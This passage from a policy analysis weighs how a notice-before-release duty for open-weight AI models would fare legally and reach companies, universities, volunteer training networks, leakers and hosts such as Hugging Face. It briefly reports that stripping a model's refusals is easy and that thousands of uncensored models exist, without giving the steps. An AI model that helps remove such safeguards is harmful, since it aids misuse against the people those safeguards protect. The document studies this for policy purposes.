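Courts can strike down even a simple filing duty if it applies to ordinary speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio village's rule requiring a permit to go door to door promoting a cause, although the permit was free and the village didn't refuse applicants. The Court objected to making citizens inform the government before they talk to their neighbours. Alder's upload is very different from a doorstep conversation, but the case shows why a notice law should exempt hobbyists and small research models.

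A standstill is harder to defend than notice alone. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, the same court that ruled for Junger, struck down a rule in Dearborn, Michigan, that required 30 days' notice for marches and other public events. Protesters often need to respond to the news within days. A developer spends months preparing a frontier model, so a 30-day wait interferes less with what it wants to communicate, particularly if it can file before training ends. The government would still need evidence that defenders use those days, and couldn't justify the wait just by copying a fixed period from another law.

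### Expression and research in Europe

European law allows prior restraint in some cases. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for aims such as national security or preventing crime. In a 1991 case about the banned memoir *Spycatcher*, the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention permits restraints before publication, but that they call for the most careful scrutiny because delaying news can deprive it of its value. A month's delay would reduce the value of a model much less than that of news.

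The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also says scientific research must be free of constraint, though lawmakers may limit this freedom if the limit is proportionate. EU export rules generally exempt basic scientific research and software in the public domain, and they don't require anything like the American encryption email.

A Dutch case shows these exemptions have limits. In 2012 the government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to publish his research on making bird flu spread between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court ruled in 2013 that officials could require it because the work went beyond basic research. An appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the case doesn't settle whether a licence can be required. Still, the government required permission to publish a scientific paper,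 which is more clearly expression than a file of weights.

### The legally safest steps

The table gives the position in the United States, where the constitutional limits are tighter.

| Step | Closest precedent | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Encryption emails from 2000 | The form may demand opinions or cover too many people |
| Short standstill | Chicago's 28-day permit process, upheld; Dearborn's 30-day notice, struck down | The government must justify the delay |
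| Pre-release assessment | Laws that require companies to disclose risks | Developers must pay for tests and may dispute what they have to report |
| Consultation | No close American precedent | Publication waits while foreign governments comment |
| Prior approval | Film licensing in *Freedman* | A prior restraint, if weights are speech |

Requiring frontier developers to send a factual notice a few weeks before release is the legally safest rule that would still be useful. Requiring only an email at the moment of release would be safer still, but it would give nobody time to prepare. A mandatory waiting period is defensible if it is short, ends automatically and applies only to models above a computing threshold. Lawmakers who also want tests could reduce the legal risk by having officials run them at public expense. They should put any power to block a release in a separate law with *Freedman*'s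 safeguards, so that a court could strike down that power and leave the duty to notify in place.

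## How would the duty reach companies, volunteers and anonymous uploaders?

The duty would have to reach developers and uploaders through national law, because a treaty would bind governments, while private companies publish nearly all powerful open-weight models. Each government would have to make its own developers file notices, then pass those notices to other countries. Companies and universities could comply fairly easily, because they have addresses and plan their releases. A volunteer group could comply if somebody coordinates it. People who strip the safeguards from a published model mostly wouldn't file, and anyone uploading a stolen model certainly wouldn't. Hosting sites could block some of these releases by refusing large uploads that lack proof of notice.

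### When a private upload counts as a state's act

International law normally holds a state responsible for what its officials do, not for what private people do. The exceptions are in the 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from the 2001 articles on hazardous activities. A private person's act counts as the state's own if the law gave that person governmental powers, the person acted on the state's instructions or under its control, or the state later adopted the act as its own.

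Control is hard to prove, as the International Law Commission illustrates with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But the Court didn't treat the contras' war crimes as American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the crimes occurred. It held the United States responsible only for its own acts, such as arming the contras.

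By that standard, Moonshot's uploads are not acts of the Chinese state. Xi Jinping has praised open source and the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences, but encouragement and permission fall well short of control. The companies also seem to decide for themselves whether to publish weights, rather than follow government orders. Baidu kept its models closed, then began publishing weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and has since kept ERNIE 5.0 closed.

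The other legal route is due diligence, which concerns what the government itself did or failed to do. Both routes applied when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the attack was not Iran's own act, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy because its officials did nothing to stop the militants. After Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation, it became Iran's act as well.

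Suppose Alder publishes the model that helps with attacks on power grids without warning anyone. If country A never required notice, A may have failed in its own duty of care. If A has a notice law, checks filings and fines companies that don't comply, it has probably met that duty, even though Alder ignored the law and country B got no warning.

A treaty could simplify part of this by dividing the work. Alder would file a notice with A's ministry, which would send it to other governments. If an official then did not send it, the failure would be A's own, and nobody would have to argue about control.

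### Two treaty models for private actors

Governments have twice written rules for dangerous private activities that cross borders, and the two sets put very different burdens on the state.

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies. A private launch also needs the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Many lawyers read this to mean that if a company from country A does something in space that breaks the treaty, A is responsible even if it supervised the company carefully and did not control what the company did.

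A similar rule for weights would give governments a strong reason to check that developers file notifications. But requiring authorisation goes further than requiring notice, and nobody can supervise a model after its weights are public. A government can also easily see a rocket launch but may never learn that somebody uploaded a file from home. Few governments would agree to accept responsibility for every such upload.

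Space law also has an example of a company ignoring a refusal at home. In 2017 American regulators denied a start-up called Swarm permission for four satellites because they thought the satellites were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the next month, and the regulators made it pay $900,000. American law could punish the company afterwards, but to prevent the launch, somebody at the launch site would have had to ask for the permit, much as a host could ask for proof of notice before publishing a model's weights.

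Governments have lighter duties under Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, shortly after the exposure of a network that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. It requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. A government that fails to do these things breaches the resolution, but it is not automatically responsible when a criminal gets past a reasonable law.

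The resolution binds countries without their signature, because the UN Security Council can impose duties on all UN members. A similar resolution on model weights would therefore cover countries that refuse to join a treaty. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, so both the US and Chinese governments would have to accept it.

Resolution 1540 may already cover a few models. Its "related materials" include technology on a country's export control list that could help someone design or produce a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. A government could argue that this covers weights that give real help with a biological weapon. Alder's model, which helps with attacks on power grids, would not be covered.

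The two approaches could be combined. Country A could be directly responsible for notices from developers that are based in A and exceed a set threshold, since it can find and supervise those companies. For everyone else, A would only be required to adopt a sensible law and make a reasonable effort to enforce it.

### Six kinds of publisher

| Publisher | Who could notify | State of origin | Is notice possible? |
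|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a known seat | The company | The country where it is based | Yes |
| Company that moves or uses a foreign affiliate | The parent or the affiliate | Open to dispute unless the rule settles it | Yes |
| University | The university | The country where it is based | Yes |
| Volunteer group | The coordinator, if there is one | The coordinator's country; otherwise unclear | Usually, if the duty applies before training |
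| Someone who removes safeguards | The uploader, who may be anonymous | The uploader's country, often unknown | In theory, but there would be thousands of notices |
| Thief or leaker | Only the developer, after discovering the theft | The developer's country, for a warning to others | No, though an urgent warning may be |

### Companies that stay and companies that move

The duty would be easy to apply to a company like Moonshot. On 24 July 2026, before the release, Uren reported when the company would publish the weights of Kimi K3. By then outside evaluators had ranked the hosted model third on one general index and second on another. An official in Beijing could therefore have told other governments the model's name, release date and rough abilities. China was clearly the state of origin, even though Moonshot used an American host.

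The duty is harder to apply when a company has links to several countries. Manus, a company that makes AI agents, moved its base from China to Singapore in 2025. If an open-weight developer did the same between finishing a model and publishing it, Chinese authorities might regard the release as Singapore's responsibility, while Singapore's authorities might know nothing about the model.

China's registration rule covers some of these moves, because it applies when a Chinese owner of a listed technology becomes foreign. But the Ministry of Commerce says export control depends on whether restricted technology leaves China, so a foreign affiliate that trains a model from scratch abroad might never trigger it. The ministry also promises automatic licences when Chinese companies export technology to their own computing centres overseas or do joint research there, so officials evidently expect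 such arrangements.

A treaty could follow the 1972 convention on liability for damage by space objects, under which a launch can have several launching states: the one that launches, the one that procures the launch, and the one whose territory or facility is used. For weights, the developer's home country, its parent company's home country and the country where training took place could all owe the duty, and a notice from any one of them would satisfy it for all. The treaty could also fix those countries on the day training ends, so that a later move would not change which countries owe the duty.

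### Universities and public laboratories

Universities publish fewer large models, but some are substantial. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

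A public university may legally be part of the state. If so, its upload would be the state's own act, and the government couldn't blame a private party for a missing notice. Whether ETH Zurich has that status depends largely on Swiss law.

A research model can matter more than its size suggests. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S1, released in July 2025, can plan how to synthesise chemical compounds and analyse protein sequences, according to ModelScope's *魔搭社区模型速递(7.20-7.26)* (2025). More than half of its 5 trillion training tokens came from scientific material. These abilities are useful to chemists and biologists, but officials might also want them tested before release.

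Universities would find it hard to give notice because a single researcher can upload a model's weights before anyone in the administration knows. But academics usually have to apply for time on a large supercomputer. The application form could include a question about whether they plan to publish the weights, and the university could use the answer to file the notice.

### Volunteers in many countries

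The largest example so far is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that people trained together over ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how it worked. Anyone could join without approval, though each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which is data-centre equipment. The training repeated a simple cycle:

1. Each participant trained their own copy of the model for 30 steps on an assigned share of the data.
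2. They compressed the resulting changes by a factor of more than 146 and uploaded them to online storage.
3. A validator program checked whether the changes improved the model, and chose which ones to use.
4. Everyone downloaded those changes and applied them, so that all the copies matched again.

Covenant-72B wouldn't have needed a notice under any sensible threshold. Training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ operations, around a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a sixth of the estimate for Kimi K2. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that the training used about 160 chips, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands for a frontier model, and notes that the model performs like Meta's Llama 2 from 2023.

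If the project had needed to give notification, Covenant AI could have filed it, since it ran the project and published progress reports and an early version of the model along the way, as in its *Checkpoint-One*. The state of origin is less obvious. Two of the researchers work at Mila, an institute in Montreal, and the participants could have been anywhere. A rule based on the coordinator's country would give a single answer, while one based on where the training happened could give as many answers as there were participants.

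The bigger problem is that every participant held a complete, up-to-date copy of the model after each cycle, so any of them could have published it before Covenant AI did. A notice filed a month before the official release would come too late, because people outside the organisation would already have the weights. For projects like this, the duty would have to apply before training starts.

A coordinator can also leave. Covenant AI quit the network in spring 2026, and the remaining members renamed it Teutonic and planned a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model they produced that summer had 10 billion parameters. It came from a 70-day contest in which independent contributors repeatedly improved the current best version. That version changed 203 times, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I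 10B*, so a duty to notify before each change would have required about three notices a day.

Other projects have more control over who takes part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. Each contributor held only one of the model's seven parts, so none could publish the whole model alone. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, ran the program that admitted machines, and it could easily have filed a notice. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a twentieth of Covenant-72B's total.

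Nous Research, another American company, has gone further in removing people from the process. Programs on a blockchain coordinate its Psyche network, which Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls "censorship-resistant". But the company wrote the software, and it announces in *The Next Phase of Psyche* which models it will train next. As long as a company makes those decisions, a government can require it to give notice. If strangers took over the network and the company left, there might be nobody a government could require to give notice.

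How soon this matters depends on how fast volunteer projects grow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest used about a thousandth as much computing power as frontier models. The amount they used had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, volunteer projects would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts they could gather enough computing power this decade.

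Volunteer projects could reach legal thresholds much sooner. If their training runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations around March 2027 and California's 10²⁶ around the end of that year. The much smaller Teutonic model is a reason to doubt that pace. Still, a network as large as Folding@home at its peak, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days.

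### Altered models

Removing a model's safeguards takes so little work that writing the notice could take longer. One popular tool needs only two lines of instructions to do this, according to WNYC, a New York public radio station.

There are also far too many altered models for officials to read a notice about each one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 uncensored models by mapping which models on sites like Hugging Face were built from other models or from shared data. Most altered models come from originals that are already public, so officials would learn almost nothing new from another notice.

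It would make more sense for the original developer's notice to cover the versions that others can be expected to make. If Alder's testers fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and report what it can then do, the notice already describes the model that an anonymous uploader will publish a few hours after release. This is less certain for the largest models, because removing their refusals often damages performance, according to CTC Sentinel (2026).

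An altered model should require its own notice when the change adds a dangerous ability that the original lacked. Adding one usually takes specialist data and substantial computing power, so a company or research group is more likely to do it than an anonymous hobbyist. But a skilled individual could do it with a small model, and officials would probably learn of that model only after it was uploaded.

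### Stolen and leaked weights

People who leak model weights can't be expected to give notice first. When someone leaked LLaMA in 2023, Meta had no planned public release to give notice of. Leaks can also come from a trusted partner. In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a strong model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Giving testers early access carries the same risk unless the weights stay on the developer's own servers.

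A developer that discovers a theft before the thief publishes the weights could warn its government, which could then warn other governments, as the 2001 Articles require in an emergency. Current rules only partly provide for this. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to report stolen weights within five days. California's duty to report critical safety incidents covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A notification law could require a report within a day or two of discovery, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

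The developer's country would be the natural one to send the warning, since its officials would hear of the theft first. The thief's country would be responsible for investigating. If a government's own hackers stole the weights and published them, the upload would be that government's act. Attribution would be simple in few other cases here, and even in this one somebody would have to prove who did it.

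### How much of the frontier comes from known companies?

Identifiable companies currently publish almost all frontier open-weight models. The strongest of late 2026 include Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, all published by such companies. Companies also lead in usage. According to Fortune (2026), the four most-used models in June on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, all came from Chinese companies.

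There seems to be no published count of frontier-level releases by type of publisher, so this estimate is rough. LLaMA and Miqu are the two best-known leaks of the past four years, which is one every two years. If companies publish 20 frontier-level models a year, they would account for about 97 or 98% of releases. Adding one model a year from a university or public laboratory would lower that to about 93%, but those publishers can give notice too. Volunteer groups don't yet release models at this level.

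The estimate counts only new models. If it included every altered copy, anonymous uploaders would probably outnumber companies many times over. A notice rule for companies would therefore cover nearly every advance in what open-weight models can do but miss most of the files that people misuse. That gap is acceptable if the aim is to warn defenders about new abilities, but a serious failing if the aim is to keep uncensored models offline.

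### Could hosts refuse the upload?

A host such as Hugging Face could fairly easily ask for proof of notice. A government would give each notice a reference number, and the host would ask for that number when somebody created a page for a very large model. The host's software could check the number against a public list. An altered model could carry the original's number, which would help the host find related copies if researchers later discovered a danger.

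Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) already give the company the power to do this, because they let it remove content at its sole discretion and change its rules with ten days' notice. But an account requires little more than a name and an email address, so an uploader could easily use a false name. The terms also state that closing an account doesn't delete copies that other users have made.

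Australia has shown that a government can get a hosting platform to put a duty on uploaders. In November 2025, the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings about models that people used to create child sexual abuse material. All account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk of such misuse, and Hugging Face must act when it learns of a breach. If it doesn't, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

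The wording, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), applies "before uploading any content". ConductAtlas labels it a duty for Australian users, but the regulator describes it as covering everyone. Either way, Australia changed the upload rules of the world's main host despite having no frontier developer of its own. According to eSafety (2026), such platforms may also have to offer reporting tools and use systems that deter this kind of misuse.

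Changing the terms was much easier than enforcing them. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face, citing a test in which seven of nine popular image-editing tools on the company's site readily undressed a photograph of a clothed woman. The company relies partly on complaints after publication, and reporting a model opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. For a frontier model, a complaint after the upload would be too late.

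Proof of notice would be simpler to enforce than a rule about harm, because a platform would only have to check that a reference number is valid. GitHub has to examine each project's context to enforce its ban on projects designed for certain harmful purposes, such as making extremist propaganda. Checking a number would also leave less room for favouritism. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found that Hugging Face had taken down models imitating China's president while leaving up similar ones of the American president.

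Choosing which uploads need a number is harder. File size is easy to measure, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes would stand out. But a dangerous model can be small, and an uploader could split a large one across several accounts. The host could also require a number from any developer on a government's list of frontier companies. This would cover small models from those companies but not from unlisted developers.

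Hugging Face would probably resist. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that governments should regulate applications, where harm occurs, and not the weights. The Next Web calls this argument self-serving, since his company distributes the weights, but also the clearest statement of the case against restricting them. The argument works well for a hiring tool, which an employer runs under employment law, but less well for a model that a criminal runs privately.

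MacCarthy thinks bans can work because American law reaches the main hosts and cloud companies. He compares the bans to laws against guns and child pornography, which reduce harm even though criminals break them. The gun comparison is weak because guns, unlike model weights, can't be copied for free. Child pornography is a closer match, and the law has at least kept it off mainstream sites. MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach offshore companies and customers.

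Tony Peng replies that weights spread worldwide within minutes. That is a good argument against relying on a host to remove a published model, and the history of WizardLM-2 supports it. It applies much less to a host that refuses the first upload, when the developer may hold the only copies. At that point, MacCarthy's claim about legal reach matters more than Peng's about speed.

Refusal would be most useful against a foreign company that wants customers. The United States can't easily fine Moonshot, but it can regulate Hugging Face, a Delaware company. The EU may have some influence too, since Hugging Face (2024) says it is based in both the United States and France. Cloud companies could add pressure by refusing to run models that lack a valid number. Moonshot would then have to file a notice or give up much of its audience abroad.

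It could also publish elsewhere. ModelScope, a model host founded by Alibaba, already had over 70,000 models and 16 million developers in June 2025, according to Li (2025). If only Hugging Face ran the check, some uploads would move to ModelScope, just as Civitai's ban sent models to Hugging Face. The Chinese government would have to impose the same check on ModelScope. Chinese hosts may find that easier in one respect, because some already identify their users. For instance, OpenCSG's *User Agreement* lets the company require real names for certain functions.

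Publishers can release a model without a host. In December 2023 Mistral released its Mixtral model by posting a torrent link on social media. A government could still penalise Mistral for skipping a notice, because it knows where the company is. But if an anonymous leaker did the same, the government would have no known publisher to penalise, and no host could refuse the upload.
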